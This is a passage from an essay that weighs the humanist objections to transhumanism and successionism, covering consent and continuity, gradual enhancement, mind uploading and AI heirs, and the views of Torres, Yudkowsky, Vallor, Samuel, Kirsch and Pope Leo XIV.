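None of this shows what AI safety advocates in general believe. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, starting with transhumanism, and Torres treats AI safety as a branch of TESCREAL. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label helps trace who influenced whom, but a person can fear AI without holding any of the other beliefs. Torres also thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence would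 probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky said of his beings of light that this "was always the point" for everyone who had been in the field a long time, but many people have since joined for other reasons.

### Consent and continuity

The best reply to Torres is that choosing to change is different from being killed and replaced by a machine. The difference lies in consent and continuity, both of which are missing when a paperclip-making AI kills someone. Consent requires that people can refuse without ruining their lives. Continuity requires either that the same person still exists afterwards or that descendants carry on what their ancestors valued.

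Torres gives consent some weight too. The 2024 essay contrasts accelerationists with radical environmentalists and with pessimists who think human life contains too much suffering. Most of the environmentalists and pessimists who welcome extinction insist that it be voluntary, whereas accelerationists could accept a takeover by force. If that distinction counts in favor of environmentalists, it should also count in favor of transhumanists who want people to choose.

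Torres's time limit raises a similar question. If it is acceptable for posthumans to replace us after a few millennia, something other than the survival of the species must explain why it would be wrong in 2100. The most likely explanation is that a slow change would give people time to agree to it and to pass on what they care about. It would also spare everyone now alive and their children and grandchildren.

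#### Gradual enhancement

Gradual enhancement seems the easiest case for the reply, but small changes add up. Suppose a woman takes a drug that improves her memory, likes the result and gives her son an improved version. Nobody has died, and she still recognizes him as hers. But if each generation kept 95 percent of what the previous one valued, about half of the original values would be left after 14 generations and about a tenth after 45 generations, or roughly 1,100 years. The first generation might be horrified by the last, even though every generation would have approved of its own change.

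Robin Hanson compares us with our ancestors to point out that values also drift without technology. But enhancement might fit a thousand years of change into a few decades, so that people live to see their values disappear.

Competition makes consent less certain. Suppose a hundred people apply for ten jobs and a brain implant gives an advantage. The first few to get the implant do well. Once all hundred have it, there are still only ten jobs, but anyone who has it removed will lose out. Each agreed to the operation, but perhaps none wanted a world in which it was necessary. A government could protect those who refuse, for example by limiting what employers may ask about, but this would be difficult if other countries did not do the same.

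Children are a harder case still because they can't consent. Torres calls Yudkowsky's outlook "digital eugenics". The comparison needs care, since the worst part of the old eugenics was its use of force. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Yudkowsky says he sees the case for letting an existing person have eternal youth without brain upgrades. But he wonders whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman ones were possible, and he compares doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. He did not propose a ban, but if society came to agree with him, parents who wanted children like themselves would face heavy pressure, and their consent to the posthuman future would mean little.

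#### Mind uploading

A person can fully consent to being uploaded even if it is uncertain whether she would continue to exist as the upload. According to The Atlantic, a scanner would record the state of every connection between her brain cells, and a computer would then run the same pattern. The futurist Ray Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who considers patterns of information the fundamental reality. If a person is her pattern, she survives uploading. The neuroscientist Randal Koene adds that she could keep backups.

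Backups also show what is wrong with the theory. If the scan leaves the original brain unharmed, there are two people who remember the same childhood, and the original is still in the chair. If the clinic then kills her, it is hard to see how the copy's existence makes this any better for her. Hans Moravec's robot surgeon replaces the brain a layer at a time, so there are never two complete people, but it is not clear whether that solves the problem or only makes it less visible.

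No experiment on the upload could show whether she had survived, because a copy with all her memories would wake up and say that the procedure had worked either way. So she might consent because of a false belief that nobody could ever correct. In that case she would be dead and something else would have taken her place, much as in the disaster that safety advocates fear, except that she would have agreed to it.

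We let adults take large risks with their own lives, and an upload who says she is happy would deserve kindness whoever she is. One person's mistake would be a private tragedy, but if everyone made it, humanity would end with nobody left to notice. Even people who are fairly confident that uploading works therefore have a reason to want some of us to stay behind. An upload would also depend on whoever owned the computer, who could pause, copy or edit her without asking, so she needs to be able to refuse things after the procedure as well as before it.

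#### AI heirs instead of children

A couple who decide to have no children and leave their house to an AI they are fond of have harmed nobody. If every couple did the same, humanity would end without anyone being killed or coerced. Yudkowsky's critics and his defenders should both find this case difficult, because everyone consents and the result is still the human extinction that Torres says transhumanism leads to.

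The choice might not be free. South Korean women had about 0.75 children each in 2024, and a population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size. If that rate continued, each generation would be little more than a third as large as the one before, and the fifth generation after today's would be less than 1 percent as large as today's. South Koreans did not collectively decide on this decline, and many say they would like more children but can't afford them or find the time. If AI made people poorer or lonelier and births fell further, the decline would look voluntary in the statistics. AI companies could make it worse by selling companions that are easier to live with than a family.

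Whether AI heirs would continue humanity depends on what they are like. Hanson treats replacement by AI as one more step in a familiar series. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he says that farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. But these replacements differed. The first factory workers were mostly the sons and daughters of farmers, who had moved to town and still wrote home. In much of Europe, the first farmers were immigrants from what is now Turkey, and their descendants largely took the place of the foragers there. AI heirs would be like the factory workers only if people had brought them up and the two generations cared about each other. Otherwise they would be more like the immigrant farmers, even if they arrived peacefully.

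If people freely chose AI heirs, and the heirs did carry on what those people loved, anyone who gives the reply to Torres would have to accept the outcome. Anyone who still thinks the outcome would be terrible must believe that human beings should continue even if no actual person wants them to. That belief is coherent, and many religious people hold it, but a defense based only on consent and continuity can't support it.

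### Humanists who belong to neither camp

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that the wish to transcend humanity is as enlightened as it sounds. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she blames it on loneliness, exhaustion and the breakdown of institutions and local networks of care, which have made it hard to have faith in other people. In her view, anti-humanists mistake this symptom of an unhealthy society for an insight. She may be right about some of them, but a man who wants to live to 170 because he enjoys his grandchildren doesn't have contempt for people.

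Vallor's standard for technology is more useful than her diagnosis. On her website, she asks whether AI can strengthen "the virtues of human wisdom, care, and creativity" and opposes using it to devalue and replace them. She wants to preserve people's best capacities, which need not mean preserving their present bodies. By her standard, an implant that helped a nurse remember each patient's fears would be welcome, but a machine that comforted the patients so that the nurse could fill in forms would not, even if the patients liked it. Her standard can therefore rule out some technologies that pass a test of consent.

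Sigal Samuel, whose May 2026 report appeared in Vox, wants a new humanism that can compete with successionism. She recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks people have begun to forget the second. She rejects the idea that humans should accept being wiped out if something more valuable can replace them, because things have value only to someone, "and we're valuable to us". Bernard Williams defended loyalty to human beings on similar grounds.

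But Samuel also thinks successionists are right that people won't look the same in a million years. She notes that farming changed our jaws and algorithms are changing our attention, so she would not forbid enhancement as such. She asks which changes we should embrace and which we should refuse, and she objects to leaving the answer to technology billionaires, some of whom want colonies in space or private cities beyond the reach of democratic governments. However, people who have altered themselves a great deal may no longer value what the rest do, and anyone who bases humanism on what is valuable to us would have to decide whether "us" still includes them.

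Pope Leo XIV takes a firmer line. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's defense of workers in the industrial age. Samuel uses the new letter as her example of a humanism that accepts technology to treat disease but not to augment the species. On her reading, the pope wants to preserve human beings as they are and would rule out even enhancements that people chose freely.

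The line between remedy and enhancement is not very clear. A measles vaccine gives healthy children a resistance that nobody is born with, and few people object to it as an enhancement. But the religious view has the great strength of not making human dignity depend on ability. Catholics believe that dignity is a gift from God, so a machine that surpassed us at everything would have no better claim to the Earth than we do. Most secular safety advocates have to find another basis for that conclusion.

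The critic Adam Kirsch is the most surprising of these humanists because he forbids almost nothing. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), he recognizes that neither literature nor liberalism could flourish in a posthuman future. But in a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he says that setting "an arbitrary limit to progress" is reactionary and incompatible with the freedom, reason and moral autonomy that humanists claim to honor. In his last sentence, he hopes that we won't have the bad luck to be born into the last generation. According to Commonweal, he suggests that even a true humanism might have to welcome, with sorrow, a world without human beings.

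Charles Rubin, who wrote the New Atlantis review, objects to Kirsch's argument on the grounds that the eventual end of our species can't justify ending it, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify suicide or murder. Rubin also doubts that people who want humanity gone really stand for freedom. That seems right about anyone who would replace us by force. Kirsch's argument works better against a ban on voluntary enhancement, where only the person who wants to change can appeal to moral autonomy.

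The theologian Gilbert Meilaender gives Kirsch a different answer. *Better Off Without Us?* (Meilaender, Haught and colleagues, 2023), a discussion guide to the magazine's symposium, quotes his view that a true humanism embraces the risks and limits of "lives that take the risk of birth". He wants to preserve the succession of parents and children, with its hopes and dangers. That would give him a reason to regret a world of AI heirs even if everyone had agreed to it. But some limits, such as a child's leukemia, are not worth embracing, and parents would rather have a cure.

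### Who can make the counter-charge

Whether a safety advocate can accuse others of abandoning humanism depends on what humanism is supposed to protect. People in this dispute use the word in at least three senses.

| What humanism protects | What would betray it | Who can make the charge consistently |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | Any posthuman takeover, even a voluntary one | Torres and Pope Leo, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom |
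| People, their children and their right to refuse | Killing them or pushing them aside without their consent | Andrew Critch, Vitalik Buterin and most others who fear AI |
| What people value, such as love and fun | A future without those things, whoever lives in it | Yudkowsky and Ord, against Nick Land |

Torres's position is consistent under the first meaning. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and would rather spend the money on ending poverty, restoring ecosystems and providing free health care. Anyone who shares that view can criticize both Yudkowsky and Verdon. But the first meaning has a serious drawback, because it also requires opposing people who want to change themselves and would harm nobody by doing so.

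The second meaning fits the public case against AI best. Critch dreads an economy that no longer needs people, and Buterin hopes people can merge with AI but wants no one to have the power to force them. Both can object to a successionist who would hand over the world without asking, without having to promise that people will look the same in a thousand years. Yudkowsky can also use this meaning when he objects to companies that gamble with everyone's lives. But he weakens his position when he says he would sacrifice all of humanity for good enough successors, because the people sacrificed would have no say.

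On the third meaning, Yudkowsky disagrees with Land, who doesn't care whether intelligence ever loves anyone or has any fun. He disagrees much more narrowly with Faggella. Both men would accept a worthy successor in principle, but Yudkowsky thinks today's methods would produce a terrible one. That lets Yudkowsky call Faggella reckless, but not accuse him of betraying humanity by ranking a good enough successor above us, since Yudkowsky does the same.

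Safety advocates who want to rely on the second meaning also owe something to people who would rather stay as they are. If enhanced people and AI systems came to run everything, those who refused enhancement would need enough land, income and political power to keep refusing, and the freedom to have unenhanced children without anyone treating it as cruelty.
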